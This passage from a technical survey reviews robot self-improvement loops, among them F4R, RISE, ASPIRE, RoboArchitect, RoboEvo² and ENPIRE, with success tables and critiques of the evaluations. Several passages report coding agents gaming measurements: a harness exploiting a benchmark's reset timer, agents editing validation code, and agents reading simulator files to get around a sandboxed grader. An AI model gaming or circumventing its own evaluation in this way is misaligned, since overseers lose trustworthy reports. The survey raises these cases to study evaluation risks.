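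*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed attempt on the real robot. An AI agent watches video of the attempt, finds the earliest mistake and names a likely cause, such as a drawer at an unfamiliar angle. The robot then photographs the objects with a camera on its wrist. Software turns the pictures into 3D models and places them in a simulated copy of the workspace, made from a short smartphone video.

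F4R varies the suspected cause of the failure around its original value and keeps unrelated conditions fixed, because a single rebuilt scene would teach the policy to handle only that scene. Another program adapts movements from earlier successes to the new scenes and keeps the ones that work. The policy trains on these movements together with its original real demonstrations, then practises in the same scenes by reinforcement learning. After that, it runs on the robot again, and any new failures start the next round.

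Yu and colleagues compared F4R with two alternatives on a real arm. One collected new human demonstrations under the conditions that had caused failures. The other used the same kind of simulated training as F4R but varied the scene broadly, without a diagnosis. Success rates averaged over four tasks were:

| | Original conditions (%) | Failure conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 62.5 | 26.25 |
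| New human demonstrations | 91.25 | 71.25 |
| Broad variation in simulation | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| F4R | 93.75 | 90.0 |

Each figure comes from 80 attempts, so F4R's lead over broad variation under failure conditions is ten successes. All three methods had an hour to prepare data. For F4R and broad variation, 50 minutes were for reconstruction and 10 were for collecting experience in 256 simulated copies. The hour doesn't include the computing needed to train the policies afterwards.

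Most of the gain came from copying the adapted movements. This stage alone raised success under failure conditions to 83.75%, compared with 32.5% for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning had little reward to learn from because the starting policy rarely succeeded in the difficult scenes.

F4R depends on a correct diagnosis, since a wrong one makes the simulator vary the wrong thing. In a separate test, the agent identified both the failed stage and the cause in 69 of 80 attempts, and in 74 after a second try. The remaining six involved slight changes in camera position or lighting. The robot was tested on the kinds of failure that training had targeted, so the results are better evidence that F4R can repair known weaknesses than that it prevents new ones. Three rounds of the loop raised success at stacking bowls from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%.

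*TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the whole workspace in simulation before any particular failure occurs. An experiment on inserting a block shows why. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations from one part of the table never succeeded in another part. Two hours of reinforcement learning there barely helped, because the robot succeeded too rarely to learn much. When the researchers added 30 simulated demonstrations from the second part before any reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded there 62.5% of the time.

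TwinRL also uses its simulated copy, or digital twin, to choose where the real robot practises. It tests the current policy in the twin from many starting positions and lists those where the success rate falls below a threshold. The real robot then practises mainly from these positions, and a person steps in when it needs help. EmbodiRSI also directs its data collection toward the policy's weaknesses, but TwinRL does this by selecting a real robot's starting positions.

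Across four tasks, TwinRL needed about 20 minutes of real practice on average, and the finished policies succeeded in 95% of attempts. The 20 minutes exclude the time spent building the twin and training in it. Timing stops once the robot has succeeded ten times in a row without help. That standard is fairly easy to meet, because a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing any given run of ten.

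The twin moves objects along programmed positions and uses simplified shapes for collisions, so the robot can learn little from it about friction or force. This may explain a result that surprised Xu and colleagues. When they started real practice with 20 successful attempts from the twin, the policy reached 100% success on a block-insertion task. When they added 40 failed attempts from the twin, success fell to 70% and training time doubled. They suggest that the twin's failures were often random and unlike the real robot's.

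### Practising inside a learned simulator

A digital twin needs a geometric model of every object, which is hard to provide for a backpack full of clothes. A world model can learn how such a scene changes from recordings. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, built one from two networks. The first generates the camera views that would follow a planned sequence of movements, and the second estimates how much progress each view shows. The score for a sequence of $H$ movements is

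$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current view, $\hat o_{t+k}$ is an imagined later view, and $V$ is the estimated progress. Suppose $V$ is 0.40 for the current view and 0.42, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54 for the next four imagined views. The imagined values average 0.48, so the movements score 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. The policy then trains with these scores as labels, much as in RECAP, but on movements that no robot has made.

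Yang and colleagues tested the result on a real two-armed robot. They also applied RECAP to the same starting policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, with the same recorded data:

| Success (%) | Demonstrations only | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks from a moving belt | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| Packing a backpack | 30 | 40 | 85 |
| Closing a box | 35 | 60 | 95 |

These are large gains on difficult tasks. The imagined practice used no robot time, but training the video network took about seven days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, then three days on eight of them for the particular tasks. The loop also needed real recordings throughout. In one set of brick-sorting tests, the success rate was 50% when real recordings made up 60% of the training data, and 5% when they made up 10%.

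#### When the policy exploits the model's errors

A policy trained in a world model learns whatever the model rewards, including its mistakes. The shallow peg in the earlier example at least existed, and a depth gauge could have exposed it. A world model can generate video of a peg going all the way in when the real peg would have jammed. The numbers here are invented:

| Movement | Real chance of success | Chance in the world model |
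|---|---|---|
| Push slowly | 60% | 60% |
| Push at an angle | 20% | 70% |

Training in the model would favour pushing at an angle, so the robot's success rate would rise in the model but fall from 60% to 20% in reality. A policy that tries a wider range of movements is more likely to find one whose success rate the model overestimates.

Errors also build up because each prediction starts from the previous imagined view. If every prediction has a 90% chance of being accurate enough, two in a row are accurate 81% of the time and ten in a row only 35%. Yang and colleagues therefore start from real recorded scenes and allow at most two consecutive rounds of imagined movement from each. This limits how far an error can spread, but the robot can still learn the wrong movement from a single bad prediction. They acknowledge that the model may produce physically impossible results in rare situations.

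Across 22 pairings of a task with a policy, success in attempts imagined by RoboCoach's world model agreed well with success in real or simulated ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (where 1 means the same order). But when people rated the physical plausibility of the imagined videos on a scale from 0.2 to 1, the model scored only 0.33 on recordings from the researchers' own laboratory, while real videos scored 1. Liu and colleagues had first tried an automatic rater, but dropped it because it scored some generated videos above the real ones.

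A world model can rank policies usefully even when much of its video looks wrong. But the 0.84 correlation came from policies that had not trained inside the model. Training there could weaken the correlation by rewarding behavior that works only because of the model's errors. RoboCoach is less exposed to this risk than RISE. If its world model attributes a failure to the wrong skill, people waste effort on 25 demonstrations, but those demonstrations still show correct movements.

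*VLAW* (2026) addresses the problem by changing the world model as well as the policy. It first trains the world model on real attempts, mixed with the large robot dataset DROID so that the model keeps its broad coverage. It also trains a reward model on the same real attempts. The world model then generates synthetic attempts, and the policy trains on those the reward model classifies as successful. *VLAW* alternates between these two stages.

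This can expose mistakes. If the policy learns to push pegs at an angle, the pegs will jam in the next real attempts, and the world model can learn from the recordings. The correction comes only after the policy has tried the movement on a real robot, and only if the recordings show clearly what went wrong. The reward model may not catch an error that the world model misses, because both learn from the same attempts.

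VLAW retrains its simulator, a world model, between rounds, whereas RISE finishes training its world model before the policy starts to practise in it. VLAW's world model supplies training data, so retraining it affects the improver. But the system doesn't revise how or when it retrains the model.

### From practice to the real robot

In all of these systems, people decide which tasks, skills or physical settings are available, and the software chooses among them. F4R gives its software the most freedom, because the agent's diagnosis determines which conditions vary and by how much. Researchers still designed the diagnostic method and chose the tasks.

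The systems differ more in how they move to hardware. In FIND, the arm receives new weights while it is practising, and nobody approves them first. The critic is the main protection, but it is not an independent check because it learns from the same experience as the network it restrains. In RoboCoach, operators check that a requested demonstration is safe to perform, but that check does not cover the resulting policy. In TwinRL, a person is ready to take over during practice on the real robot.

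F4R tests each refined policy on the real robot, using earlier failures and new arrangements. Simulated results alone would be a poor basis for approval. Across 24 policies, success in the rebuilt scenes correlated with success on the real robot at 0.76, and Yu and colleagues caution that the simulated score is not an exact estimate of the real one. For a robot at work, the same tests would have to be run on a machine kept apart from customers before the new policy took over.

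## Loops that change the code that runs the robot

F4R's agent diagnosed failures on a real robot, but it always responded with more training. A coding agent can also repair the program that runs the robot while every neural network stays frozen. After the robot fails a task, the agent reads a record of the attempt and edits a skill or another part of the harness. The robot then tries again, and the system keeps the edit if the results improve. The improvement survives a reset because the edit is saved in a file.

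### ASPIRE

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a system from Nvidia and four universities in which coding agents write robot programs in Python. The programs call functions that people supplied for finding objects, planning movements and controlling the gripper. On LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark that moves the objects or changes the instructions of familiar tasks, one task goes through six steps:

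1. An agent writes a program and runs it on 15 versions of the task, with the objects in different places.
2. The software records each function call with its inputs, its result and the camera images just before and after it.
3. The agent uses this record to find the call that failed, edits the program and runs it again.
4. If success stays low, the agent writes several different programs per round, building on the best three so far.
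5. The agent proposes useful repairs as skills. A second agent tries the original task with each skill, and a coordinating agent adds those that work to a shared library.
6. The finished program runs on 50 new versions of the task, which give the reported score.

One simulated household robot kept failing to reach a radio on a table. The record showed that the vision function had found the radio but the navigation function kept returning a planning error. The program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 cm of the table's edge, which the collision check rejected as too close. So the agent left the vision and grasping code alone and made the program try approaching from other directions.

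The library entry from this repair is more general than a program for fetching radios. It describes the symptom, when to use the repair and what to do, and agents working on other tasks can read it as advice. Some entries describe how to find faults in a program, so they count as part of the improver under Han and colleagues' test.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding agent, ASPIRE succeeded in 72% of attempts across 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks, compared with 18% for an earlier coding system, CaP-Agent0, and 13% for the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$. Programs written without repair succeeded 14% of the time. Debugging with the detailed records raised that to 62%, and the wider search in step 4 added another 10 points.

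Changing the language model made an even larger difference on some tasks. On one group of ten tasks, the same debugging procedure reached 15% with GPT-6 Luna, 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. As with Unitree Rehearsal, a fair test of the loop has to keep the model fixed.

Lu and colleagues tested the skill library by giving Opus 4.6 longer, unfamiliar tasks and allowing no debugging. The success rate was 4.7% with an empty library, 13.7% with skills from 25 earlier tasks, 21.5% with skills from 50 and 30.5% with skills from 90. This is good evidence that the stored skills are useful, although most attempts still failed.

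Skills from simulation also helped on a real two-armed robot with different controls. With a matching skill, GPT-5.5's success at lifting a soda can rose from 13 to 19 out of 20, and the model used about a ninth as many tokens, the units of text it processes. Success with a drawer rose from 0 to 11 out of 20. The researchers picked the relevant skill for each task, so the test doesn't show whether the system could have found those skills itself in a large library.

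In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra used the same kind of robot to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes in the first episode to 3 in the third. This is weaker evidence that the saved skills helped, because all three episodes took place in one session and the model could also draw on its earlier conversation. The robot also completed three turns in the first episode and 25 in the last, so fixed work such as inspecting the cube was spread over more turns. A fresh session with only the saved skills would be a better test.

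### RoboArchitect

ASPIRE's programs control the robot without a trained policy. *RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a frozen policy and a harness that simply passes its actions to the robot. Claude Opus 5 uses recordings of the failures to revise the harness, which can also call object detectors, a grasp generator and other ready-made tools. The system reruns the training episodes and keeps the revision only if the success rate rises. It allows up to five revisions, which together cost less than $150 on average.

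Across ten combinations of policy and benchmark, the average score rose from 9.7% to 43.3% on new arrangements of familiar tasks, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. One benchmark, VLABench, gives partial credit, so these averages are not pure success rates. All the tests were in simulation, and the Czech news site Centrum.cz cautions that the results do not automatically carry over to industrial robots.

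Many of the repairs are simple. One policy kept pushing a jammed arm into a juice carton until the carton tipped over. The revised harness compares the commanded movement with the actual one and, if they keep differing, lifts the arm clear before calling the policy again.

On two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues could compare the new harness with ordinary training, because versions of the same policy trained on those benchmarks already existed:

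| Score (%) | Original policy | With revised harness | Policy trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new scenes | 7.3 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2 | 72.5 | 32.1 |
| WidowX arm, new scenes | 0.0 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| WidowX arm, new tasks | 0.0 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

The harness did better than the trained policy in three of the four comparisons, but it also had vision and grasping tools that the policy lacked. The original policy was no help on the WidowX tasks because it commanded an open gripper at every step. The revised harness stopped calling it and controlled the arm directly, so the gain came from a new program rather than better use of the policy. On VLABench, the coding model also replaced the policy with its own control program. The other eight combinations improved less, from an average of about 11% to 37% on new scenes.

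The revised harnesses also keep a memory between attempts. On the WidowX arm, for example, the harness records how high up an object the fingers should close. The arm failed to lift a carrot when the fingers closed at 18% of its height, but succeeded at 45%. Each test began with an empty memory, so only the memory's design carried over from training, and the robot had to collect the numbers again.

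### RoboEvo²

A repair in the harness leaves the policy as weak as before, and calling a language model during a task is slow and costs money. *RoboEvo²* addresses this by turning successful repairs into training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboEvo²*, describe a loop that changes both code and weights:

1. The policy attempts a batch of tasks, and a success check separates the failures.
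2. For each failure, GPT-6 Astra, the coding agent, looks for a repair in three ways at once. It can use code alone, code guided by a demonstration, or code that also calls the policy.
3. If more than one repair works, the system picks the one with the smoothest movement. The agent then adds useful skills, lessons and rules for calling the policy to the harness.
4. The policy trains on its own successes and on the successful repairs.
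5. An automatic comparison runs the old and new versions on the same tasks from the same starting positions. It keeps an update only if success improves.

In step 4, the policy also learns from pairs of movements that begin in the same situation, one a failure and the other its repair. Let $\delta^+$ be the change in the policy's error on the repair since the round began, and $\delta^-$ the change in its error on the failed movement. The main training penalty for a pair is

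$$L_{\text{gap}} = \big(\max(\Delta, -m) + m\big)^2, \qquad \Delta = \delta^+ - \delta^-$$

The target gap, $m$, is 1 in the LIBERO-Pro experiments, and the penalty starts at 1. If the policy moves closer to the repair, so that its error there falls by 0.3, and further from the failure, so that its error there rises by 0.2, then $\Delta$ is −0.5 and the penalty drops to 0.25.

With this formula alone, the penalty can be zero even when the policy has become worse at the repair. For example, if the error on the repair rises by 0.5 and the error on the failure rises by 1.5, $\Delta$ is −1 and there is no penalty. A second term therefore penalises any increase in error on the repair and large increases in error on the failure. After one round, the policy succeeded 20.1% of the time when it trained only on successful movements, 29.9% with the gap penalty and 32.1% with both terms.

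#### Eight rounds in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 800 LIBERO-Pro episodes with starting positions kept out of the loop:

| Round | Policy alone (%) | Policy with harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 42.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 86.0 |
| 6 | 76.8 | 86.8 |
| 7 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 90.5 |

Most of the policy's gain came in the first five rounds. The coding agent's cost also fell, from about $431 to $99 per round. In two repeats of the full run, the policy alone ended at 82.1% and 84.9%, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

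To separate the effects of code and weights, Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with either the code or the weights frozen. The combined system rose from 30.4% to 46.1% when only the harness code changed, to 49.0% when only the policy weights changed, and to 68.3% when both changed. The separate gains add up to 34.3 points, so they would account for most of the 37.9-point joint gain.

The policy's score without the harness shows a stronger connection between the two. After three rounds, the policy alone scored 52.3% when the harness had also been improved, compared with 33.6% when the harness had stayed fixed. Since the harness wasn't used in this test, it can only have helped by making the training better. It therefore acts as part of the improver as well as the learner, though this doesn't settle whether the loop is recursive.

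The results also show how forgetting can go unnoticed in a loop. RoboEvo² normally penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Without that penalty, the policy did just as well on LIBERO-Pro, at 84.3%, but its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks was 72.0% instead of 92.5%. The automatic comparison could not have caught this drop if it tested only the new tasks.

On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the policy started with 2,500 demonstrations. Adding 5,000 trajectories from the loop gave 77.5% success, while adding 5,000 ordinary demonstrations in varied scenes gave 67.2%. Mirchandani and colleagues, by contrast, found self-collected data less useful than extra demonstrations. One likely reason for the difference is that RoboEvo²'s data includes repairs the policy could not have found by itself.

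#### On a real humanoid

Liu and colleagues then moved the harness from simulation to a Unitree G1-D, a two-armed humanoid. They adapted how the harness connects to the robot but didn't adapt the harness's skills. On four tasks, including stacking bowls and putting a toy in a drawer, the harness succeeded 47.5% of the time without a trained policy.

The harness first collected 10 successful demonstrations of each task, which the researchers used to train a policy. When that policy failed, an operator returned the robot and objects to roughly where they had been before the mistake, and the agent searched for a repair. This produced another 20 demonstrations per task, or 120 in total.

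| Training and control | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on 200 human demonstrations | 80.0 |
| Policy trained on 120 harness-collected demonstrations | 85.0 |
| The second policy, with the harness | 95.0 |

Each figure comes from 40 attempts, so the difference between 80% and 85% is only two successes, and the two policies were probably about equally good. The result is still useful because nobody had to steer the robot through the 120 demonstrations. However, people still had to reset the scene after failures, and Liu and colleagues do not report how long this took. The experiment also involved much less repetition than the eight rounds in simulation.

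### What an engineer can read in the code

When a policy pushed a toaster-oven door too gently to close it, RoboArchitect's coding model added a rule that makes the push stronger. An engineer can read that rule, limit the force or delete the rule. If training had fixed the same problem, the change would be spread across many of the network's weights, with no single line to inspect. Old versions of code are also easy to keep, which helps engineers undo a bad change. RoboEvo², for example, saves the earlier revisions of each skill.

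Reading the code can also show that a score improved for the wrong reason. One simulated benchmark resets its scene every 150 steps. RoboArchitect's harness stored this number and used it to finish placing objects before the next reset. The trick helps on the benchmark but would be useless in a kitchen. It would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

Wu and colleagues call the revisions "fully interpretable", which is too strong for the robot's behaviour as a whole. A readable rule may depend on a vision model that mistakes one object for another. Sensible rules can also work badly together. In one test, a rule for taking over from a struggling policy activated after the policy had opened a drawer, and the harness pushed the drawer shut. Someone reading the rule could easily have missed this problem, which a later revision fixed.

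### How a skill library decays

A skill library can get worse even if every skill worked when the system added it. ASPIRE's average improved as its library grew, but its success on one stove task fell from 68% with skills from 50 tasks to 26% with skills from 90. Lu and colleagues suggest that old or misleading entries can cause such drops. Chance may also contribute, because ASPIRE's results vary a lot on individual tasks. In three runs that each began with an empty library, it opened a middle drawer in 0%, 100% and 0% of attempts.

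The evidence from software agents is better. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), an agent chose the right skill about 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills. Accuracy fell to 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256, though organising the skills into a hierarchy helped. *Skill++* (2026) finds that a new skill often displaces a similar one that the task needs, or that general and duplicate skills fill the few places on the agent's shortlist.

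Agents with small libraries can fail to use any skill. In tests with up to 30 skills, *Skill-Use* (2026) finds that this happened often, but agents rarely chose the wrong skill. Better descriptions may help with both problems, while deleting similar skills mainly helps agents avoid choosing the wrong one.

Retrieving the wrong memories can also make robots perform worse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes MEMO, a robot system that groups related memories. When researchers removed the grouping, the system retrieved irrelevant entries and success on one task fell from 100% to 40%.

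*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes how changes to the underlying software can break a skill or make two skills incompatible. On a robot, hardware changes can also break a skill. Suppose a camera reports every object 8 mm too far to the left, and a coding agent compensates by shifting the grasping skill's target 8 mm to the right. If a technician later recalibrates the camera, the old correction makes the gripper miss by 8 mm, even though the skill's code hasn't changed and its original test result is still on file.

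ASPIRE would not catch this by itself, because it tests a skill only before adding it. It also has no step for removing old skills. RoboEvo² has a stronger check, which requires each edit to leave earlier successes with the same skill intact. But a new calibration may not involve an edit, and without one the check would not run.

*SkillOps* (2026) tests a system that regularly checks a skill library for duplicate, broken and incompatible skills. With 2,000 skills in the library, the system succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, more than 31 percentage points above the next-best method. The share of damaged skills rose with the library's size in this test, so the results don't show how much harm size alone would do.

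Regular testing takes longer on a real robot. With 200 skills, ten attempts per skill and two minutes per attempt, one full check would take about 67 hours. Simulation could find many software conflicts faster, but it would not detect that a real camera had moved. A practical compromise would be to retest only the skills that depend on a part whenever someone repairs or recalibrates it. The library would need to record those dependencies.

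### Who set the limits

People decided what the coding agents could use and how to judge their edits:

| | ASPIRE | RoboArchitect | RoboEvo² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied at the start | Functions for vision, planning and movement | Frozen policies, vision and grasping tools | Robot functions, basic skills, demonstrations |
| Test for keeping a change | A second agent repeats the success | Higher success on training episodes | Higher success than the old version on matched tasks |
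| Limit on the search | Fixed number of search rounds | Five revisions | Fixed trial budget for each failure |

In simulation, the definition of success came from the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues do not say who or what judged each attempt on the G1-D. The tests in the table are for choosing between research versions, not for checking releases.

The supplied functions also limit what the agents can invent. For example, RoboEvo²'s basic skills do not include force-controlled contact, so its agent can change where and how fast the gripper moves but cannot write a skill that presses with a chosen force unless someone first adds that function. The agents in these three systems also could not edit the program that trains the policy. RoboEvo² used the same training program in every round.

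## Loops that change the training code

RoboEvo²'s agent could not edit its training program. Such a program contains many decisions that researchers usually make themselves, such as which learning algorithm to use, how much old data to include and how far the policy may move from its demonstrations. Like a new reward, a change to one of these decisions affects the robot only through the next training run, and it affects every later run if it stays in the program.

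In *ENPIRE*, from June 2026, researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley let coding agents change the training code and test the changes on real robots. Agents and people first set up the conditions for testing. The agents then search without further help for a better way to train.

### Stage one: making a task testable

A coding agent can test ordinary software by running it again. When the test is a robot putting a pin in a hole, something has to check whether the pin went in and take it out before the next attempt. ENPIRE's agents write programs to do both, and to keep the robot within safe limits.

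The safety limits restrict where the arms can go and how they can move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure and starts a reset. The grippers also have a force limit, so a misaligned part should make the robot stall before it breaks anything.

For the success check, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how fast the check must be, what share of the attempts it accepts must be real successes, and what share of real successes it must accept. In the zip-tie task, the agent tested its check on labelled recordings that it could study but not train on, and it could not change how the test was scored. The finished check uses two cameras, because one view can give false positives, and takes less than 150 milliseconds. For pin insertion, the agent combined the camera view with an estimate of force and the gripper's height, the measurement needed to detect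 the shallow peg in the earlier example.

The reset program uses ready-made tools for finding objects and planning movements. To reset a GPU (graphics processor) installation, it locates the motherboard and the slot, then has the robot pull the GPU out and carry it back to a starting position. The program detects slipping partly from the load on the gripper's motor.

For tasks that need precise contact, the reset prepares the robot to start at the hardest part. For example, it picks up a pin and holds it over the hole before the attempt begins. This saves robot time, but the success rate then mainly measures insertion and is little evidence of whether the trained policy could pick up the pin.

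The agents revise these programs in response to human assessments. The researchers then lock the programs for stage two, so any mistake left in the success check affects every later experiment.

### Stage two: searching for a better recipe

Each agent receives a task description, a small training program and write access to it. For pin insertion, the goal is 50 successes in a row. One round goes roughly like this:

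1. The agent reads research papers and records of earlier attempts, then proposes a change.
2. It edits its own copy of the training program.
3. It trains a policy, or writes a control program, and runs it on the robot.
4. The locked programs score each attempt and reset the scene.
5. The agent studies the results and shares its code through Git, a system for tracking versions of software. Other agents can copy the change or merge it with their own.

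The full fleet has eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and an agent. The agents can run commands without asking permission and have unrestricted internet access.

A chart of one pin-insertion run numbers the agents' ideas up to 86, over about three hours. A few of them produced most of the progress. The best was a penalty for moving away from demonstrated actions, which raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 points. A common form of this penalty in reinforcement learning is

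$$L = -Q(s,\pi(s)) + \beta\,\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in situation $s$, $Q$ is a critic's estimate of its value, $a$ is the recorded action, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that recorded action. Training lowers $L$, so it favours actions that the critic rates highly and that stay close to the recording. A later change to the penalty's strength added 0.4 points. Mixing demonstrations into the robot's practice data had added 3.8, and cutting the number of examples per training step from 1,024 to 512 added 0.9.

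These techniques are familiar, and the agents' training system already included PLD, a reinforcement-learning method that some of the same researchers had published in 2025. *ENPIRE* reports that the agents reached 100% on pin insertion faster than PLD did with people in the loop. This is useful engineering, but it is better evidence that agents can tune a strong method than that they can invent one.

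Another version of the chart, on the *ENPIRE* project page, labels a 12.5-point rise "Re-evaluate". That rise is larger than the gain from any named training idea. If the label means that the agents retested existing policies, part of the curve's rise came from a new measurement and not from better training.

### What the agents could edit

| Part of the system | During stage two |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and its settings | Agents can edit |
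| Control programs | Agents can edit |
| Policy weights | Change through training |
| Data and saved policies from the current session | Agents can reuse |
| Success check, reset program and safety limits | Locked after stage one |
| Task and target | Set by people |
| Language model that drives the agents | Fixed |

GPT-5.5, for example, could write a better training program for the robot, but its own weights did not change during the experiment (last row). A more capable language model would have to come from its developer.

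The locks matter because agents with this much access could otherwise raise the score by changing the test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that an edit to the reward, data or evaluation script can alter the measurement used to judge that edit. It describes an agent that enlarged a policy network, changed its learning schedule and fixed the validation code in the same run. Each change may have been sensible, but a higher validation score would then be hard to interpret.

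A test described as locked may not be secure. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept its grading program in a separate container, but agents still found ways around the separation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

### Three agents on simulated and real robots

The researchers compared three agents, each a language model working through software that lets it run commands and edit files: GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. The agents' first task was Push-T, in which a robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it. For this task, the agents wrote control programs and did not train neural networks.

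Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code all solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. The researchers attribute the failures to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary between attempts and machines. A simulator gives an agent much more consistent evidence about whether an edit helped. For later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine control programs with trained policies.

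The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that Codex performed best in most cases. On an easier version of real Push-T, Codex with GPT-5.5 was fastest, but Opus 4.7 did worse in Codex than in Claude Code, so the results compare pairs of models and software. Newer versions of all three models have since appeared.

Another test on the easier task varied how Codex received visual information. It first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, after 72 minutes when it could use only what its own code extracted from them, and after 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate model about each image. The researchers suggest that the repeated questions slowed it down.

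This fits the results of a much larger simulated experiment by researchers at Bosch, Nvidia and Berkeley. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) covers 631 configurations and about 28,000 runs by coding agents. The agents often had enough information but failed to turn it into the right change to the policy.

ENPIRE's agents also found a way to improve a VLA without retraining it. In RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, an agent used detection and motion-planning tools to move the gripper above an object before the grasp. The combination did better than both the VLA alone and a coding agent that used the tools without repeated improvement. The researchers transferred the strategy to a real robot, which used it to pick up scissors and cut a zip tie.

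### More robots, more tokens

Going from one robot to eight cut the time to solve real Push-T from about five hours to two. Four robots took about three hours, according to Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia*. On pin insertion, the time fell from over 90 minutes with one robot to about 40 with eight.

The larger fleet was faster but less efficient. Its eight stations ran for two hours, using 16 station-hours, while the single robot used five. With perfect scaling, the fleet would have solved Push-T in under 40 minutes. The robots also spent a smaller share of the time moving, because the agents spent more of it reading and summarising each other's work.

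Tokens per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. For pin insertion, eight agents working for 40 minutes put in about 3.6 times as many agent-minutes as one agent working for 90, and total token use rose by more than that.

The comparison of one, four and eight robots doesn't separate the effect of sharing code from the effect of having more agents. Eight agents working separately would probably also find a good recipe sooner than one, because they can try more ideas at once. A fair test would compare the fleet with eight agents that cannot see each other's code.

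### What 99% success means

ENPIRE's best-known result is a 99% success rate on tasks such as Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. The main condition is that the robot can try up to eight times ("pass@8" on the project page). The Decoder and Techzine both reported the figure without that condition.

If the tries were independent, with probability $p$ of success on each, the earlier formula for $N$ proposals would apply with $N = 8$. Setting $1-(1-p)^8$ equal to 0.99 gives

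$$p = 1-0.01^{1/8} \approx 0.44$$

So a robot that succeeds only 44% of the time per try could still score 99%.

*ENPIRE* states that the tries are not independent, because each retry comes after the policy has observed the previous failure, so its robots did not necessarily succeed on 44% of first tries. Two hypothetical robots could both score 99% with very different first-try success rates. One inserts the pin on the first try 99% of the time and never recovers from a miss. The other always misses first, then uses what it saw to succeed on the second try 99% of the time. The second robot would be a poor choice for a fast assembly line.

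The researchers argue that recovery is important in precise work, and a robot that notices and corrects a miss is indeed more useful than one that gives up. Reporting the first-try success rate beside the eight-try rate would show how much of the result came from precision and how much from recovery. It would also make comparison with other robots easier, since many of their scores are based on one try.

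The target of 50 successes in a row is much stricter than TwinRL's ten, but it doesn't establish a 99% success rate either. A policy that succeeds in 94% of episodes would pass a given 50-episode test about 5% of the time, and an agent that keeps testing gets several chances to pass.

### From pins to GPUs

The researchers normally delete the old recordings, saved policies, logs and state of the code before a new session. For GPU insertion, they kept only a summary that the agents had written after the pin-insertion session, describing how their training recipes had developed and what they had learned. The researchers added this summary to the instructions for the new task.

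The GPU agents therefore received advice about training, but not the trained pin policy or its recordings. With such advice, they might try a penalty for straying from the demonstrations sooner, which could save hours of experiments. The advice is part of the improver as Han and colleagues define it, but that alone does not make the loop recursive.

*ENPIRE* reports a high success rate on GPU insertion with the summary. To find out what the summary contributed, the researchers would need to compare agents with and without it, using the same language model and the same amount of robot time. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of similar systems, list ENPIRE as lacking both this kind of control and restarts on a matched budget.

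Inherited experience can also make agents worse. In SEAR's simulated tests, agents carried a library of code and written notes from task to task. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 had written. In another experiment, an Opus agent wrote a faulty success check and saved the check's result as a fact. The check later marked 699 attempts as successful, 91% of them wrongly. That run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

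### Related systems

No other group appears to have published a replication of ENPIRE's real-robot results. Several projects automate similar work, but they mostly run the loop in simulation.

An earlier project, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), used Claude to improve the walking of a simulated four-legged robot. Claude edited the code, started training runs and replaced those that stalled, while a person supervised the research. *HARBOR* (2026) automates more of the preparation. Its agents write the simulated task, the reward and the training setup for several simulators. The researchers then tested the trained policies on real robots in four tasks. Nautilus, described in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), is more restrictive. It fixes how policies, robots and benchmarks connect so that an agent can assemble a training process from them.

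SEAR gives a useful comparison between writing a robot program and training a network. In one mode, an Opus agent collected successful attempts by control programs and used them to train the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$. It had the same development time as agents that only wrote programs:

| Simulated tasks | Control programs (%) | Trained VLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | 91.8 | 90.6 |
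| robosuite | 97.1 | 61.0 |
| RoboLab | 68.0 | 47.2 |

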